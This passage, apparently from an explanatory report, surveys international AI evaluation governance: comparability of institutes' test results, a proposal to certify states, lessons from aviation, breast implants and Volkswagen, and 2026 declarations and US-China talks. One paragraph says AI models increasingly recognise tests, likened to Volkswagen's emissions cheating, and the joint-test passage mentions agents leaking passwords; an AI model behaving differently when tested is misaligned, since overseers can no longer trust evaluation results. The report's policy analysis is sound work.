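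In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to publish best practice on evaluation that July. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she wanted to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and that the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos had attracted interest abroad. The guidance appeared on time, and the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first such document. It says members discussed the guidance in Seoul, along with unsolved problems in testing agents. Some members also work in pairs. 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) reports that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October, a two-day meeting of 30 people.

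### Are the results comparable yet?

The members' methods have become more alike, but their results aren't comparable yet because small choices in testing can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, and an institute that allows five will report 83%. A minister who saw only the two figures might think they described different models.

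The definition of failure matters as much as the number of attempts. On the unintended traps in the third joint test, an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless job or couldn't operate its tools. Two agents could therefore both pass 60% of these tasks even if one failed the rest by leaking passwords and the other because it couldn't send an email. Translation was also difficult because the agents' tools consist of code, and the testers had to decide which parts a programmer in Seoul or Nairobi would leave in English.

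Members can settle such questions in advance when they run a joint test, but in their ordinary work on commercial models nothing obliges them to use the same settings or even to publish the ones they used. As far as the public record shows, the Network has no common scale or pass mark. Because of the American centre's silence, nobody outside government can compare its assessment of a model with the British one.

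### Certifying states instead of companies

States don't need identical tests if they can trust each other's regulators. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a way to create that trust in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They want an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to deal with its own developers. It would work like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees civilian AI. Military AI stays outside the scheme.
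2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on developers in its territory.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and how well it enforces them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members ban imports of goods that involve AI from an uncertified state. They can also refuse to sell that state the specialised chips it needs.

The organisation would rarely have to look inside a model, so it would need fewer testers and hold fewer secrets than a body that did the testing itself. One state could meet the standards with a public laboratory and another with licensed auditors.

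The import ban gives a reluctant state a reason to join. In the running example, a host with 60% of the benefit and 20% of the harm loses only 0.01 units per model by testing. It gets 6 units of benefit per model, and if 1 of those units comes from sales to members, it would lose that unit by staying out. A host that bears only 10% of the harm loses 0.41 units by testing, which is still less than 1, so it would join too.

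But members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose a member receives 10% of the world's benefit and bears 10% of the harm, and half of the harm it bears comes from use within its borders. If it bans every model from an uncertified host, it gives up 1 unit of benefit per model and avoids 0.25 units of harm, a net loss of 0.75 units. Once the host gives in and tests its models, the member gains about 0.27 units per model. It would take nearly three years of these gains to make up for a one-year ban.

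The ban's effect depends largely on whether the United States helps impose it or is subject to it. The scheme should work well against a small country that hopes to attract developers with weak rules, but using it against the United States would mean giving up most of the leading models. If the United States joined, few countries could realistically stay out, because they buy American models and chips. The United States looks unlikely to join for now, as President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

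Enforcement would also be difficult. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at the border, but they can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car's brakes.

### How aviation does it

Trager and colleagues based their proposal partly on civil aviation, where a similar system already works. A country's aviation authority certifies the aircraft built there. Under a 1944 treaty, other countries accept those certificates if the authority's requirements meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards. Since 1999 it has also audited national authorities, checking for example whether a country has enough trained inspectors and whether they follow up on the faults they find.

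ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries act on its findings. In 2015 it announced a serious weakness in how Thailand's aviation authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes, although no Thai airliner had crashed. Later that year the United States, which runs its own assessments, also lowered Thailand's rating. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, after Thailand reorganised its authority and rechecked its airlines, but the United States didn't restore the higher rating until 2025. Thailand lost money because its regulator was weak, which is how Trager and colleagues want their penalty to work.

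The system has been less successful with the most powerful authority, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ICAO's audits did not reveal the FAA's errors in certifying the 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, the EU followed a day later, and the United States did so the day after that. European officials reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves before letting it fly again. They could do so because Europe had kept its own engineers while recognising American certificates. A country that closed its AI institute after signing a recognition agreement would not be able to carry out its own review.

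Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks. Governments agreed on many of the technical standards over decades, and a crash is hard to hide. An aircraft's design doesn't change after certification, whereas a developer may update an AI model several times a year.

### Implants and diesel cars

European product safety rules show what can happen when nobody checks the certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality controls in 1997, which allowed it to sell its implants throughout the EU. It also exported them to other continents. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

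The fraud continued until 2010, when French officials inspected the manufacturer themselves after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women in 65 countries had the implants, which were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. The founder went to prison, but the company was bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the rules at the time did not generally require surprise inspections, but a French court still found the certifier negligent in 2021.

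The EU kept mutual recognition but changed how it works. A 2017 regulation requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and experts from other member states now help decide who may be a certifier. But too few certifiers met the new requirements in time, and the EU had to postpone some deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep devices on the market.

Volkswagen deceived its regulators with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. The software was in about 11 million diesel cars, about 8.5 million of them in Europe, where one country's approval was valid in all the others. American university researchers found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on the road, and American regulators made the fraud public in 2015. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars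 itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

AI models also increasingly recognise tests, possibly without any engineer intending it. Under mutual recognition, every member would then accept the same misleading result. German officials approved many of the Volkswagens while the company was one of Germany's largest employers, and an American institute that certified OpenAI's models for the rest of the world would be in a similar position. A recognition agreement for AI should therefore let members repeat each other's tests without notice and stop recognising an institute that won't allow it.

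### The case for and against one body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international organisations to compare a central body with a patchwork of smaller ones.

They argue that a central body can have more political influence than a patchwork of separate organisations, and is more efficient. A small state can send a delegation to one organisation but not to ten, so a patchwork favours countries with many diplomats. A central body can also stop states from taking a dispute to whichever forum is likely to agree with them. A central testing body could keep scarce experts together and give every member the same report on the same day.

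A central body, however, may be slow to set up and change. If its founders had listed the required tests in 2020, they would probably have left out tests for agents that break into foreign websites. States also face a choice between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules keep some states out and weak ones achieve little. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a good design could justify centralisation, but that being stuck with a bad central body could be worse than a patchwork. They expected the patchwork to last for some time, and it has.

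They advised watching whether the patchwork becomes coordinated on its own. The Network's joint tests are some evidence that this is happening, at least for methods, but there is little sign of it for binding rules.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. According to the review, proposals based on organisations set up decades ago often underestimate how much international politics has changed. States now tend to extend existing organisations and sign non-binding agreements instead of treaties. Another question in the review is whether members should decide by consensus or by majority. In a testing body, consensus would let a state block a verdict on a developer it hosts, while majority voting could produce a verdict opposed by the only government able to enforce it.

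Advocates of a central body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the agency inspect their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises don't have to accept the same inspections. If AI followed this pattern, the agency would inspect Norway and Kenya while the United States and China decided what to show it. The inspections would miss most of the danger, because those two countries lead the development of frontier models.

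Another difference is that the agency's inspectors check quantities of material. If a plant has declared 100 kilograms of plutonium and can show only 90, it has to explain the gap. Counting would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Counting works better for chips and data centres, so nuclear inspection is a more useful precedent for verifying a limit on training than for finding out whether a model helps people grow viruses. The agency also cannot punish anyone. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the same five nuclear powers can veto a response.

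A smaller central body looks more practical. It could audit national institutes, as ICAO audits aviation authorities, and test open-weight models for members that have no institute. The few institutes able to examine closed models would continue to do so and share their verdicts, which the body would help make comparable. The body wouldn't need developers' most sensitive secrets, and members could give it more tasks later if it did well. But it would have to audit the American centre, and the United States would have to agree.

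### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call signed by 22 leaders, representing 20 states and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

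The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among them. The call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody. The signatories ask companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but only governments can make a test mandatory, and the signatories don't promise to do so.

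France organised the next attempt, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The Dutch government's list of signatories, on Government.nl, includes nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and companies such as Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), Canada's first list had only six of those countries, but it also included the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups.

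Five countries signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. China, Germany and the EU aren't on the Paris list. Neither is the United States, although its Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

The declaration goes further than the call on evaluation. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do this, a regulator in Kenya could see how many times two institutes had let a model try each task, and could explain a difference between results of 30% and 83%. The declaration also gives the Network a role in making methods and results more comparable.

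Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They make a weaker promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer could argue that its current contracts are enough. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they don't say who should pay.

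The declaration sets no deadline for the repository. *International security of the AI* (2026), a report from the small outlet Libnanews, notes that the French presidency's announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties. It also says that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, and that Britain plans to promote international AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 meeting would at least include the United States and China.

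### The United States and China

The two countries signed neither text, but they have begun to talk. In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

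Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the dialogue. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, keep humans in control and let each country alert the other to serious incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also wanted the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models.

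On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

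Bessent had earlier met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue in which each side could warn the other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But as far as the public record to early December shows, the two governments haven't published rules for such warnings, run a test together or exchanged results.

The United States and China are still competing. Three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither country is likely to recognise the other's certificates soon. China would probably gain more from joint testing, because American institutes can already test DeepSeek's published models without permission, while Chinese institutes can't do the same with closed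 American ones.

Rival states have inspected each other before. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991. Since then, each country's inspectors have checked the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has verified both. By 1991, however, both countries had returned to civilian government and had spent several years visiting each other's nuclear sites.

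As a much less intrusive first step, the United States and China could each run the same set of harmless questions on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, then compare scores and settings. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and if the scores differed, their testers could work together to find the technical cause.
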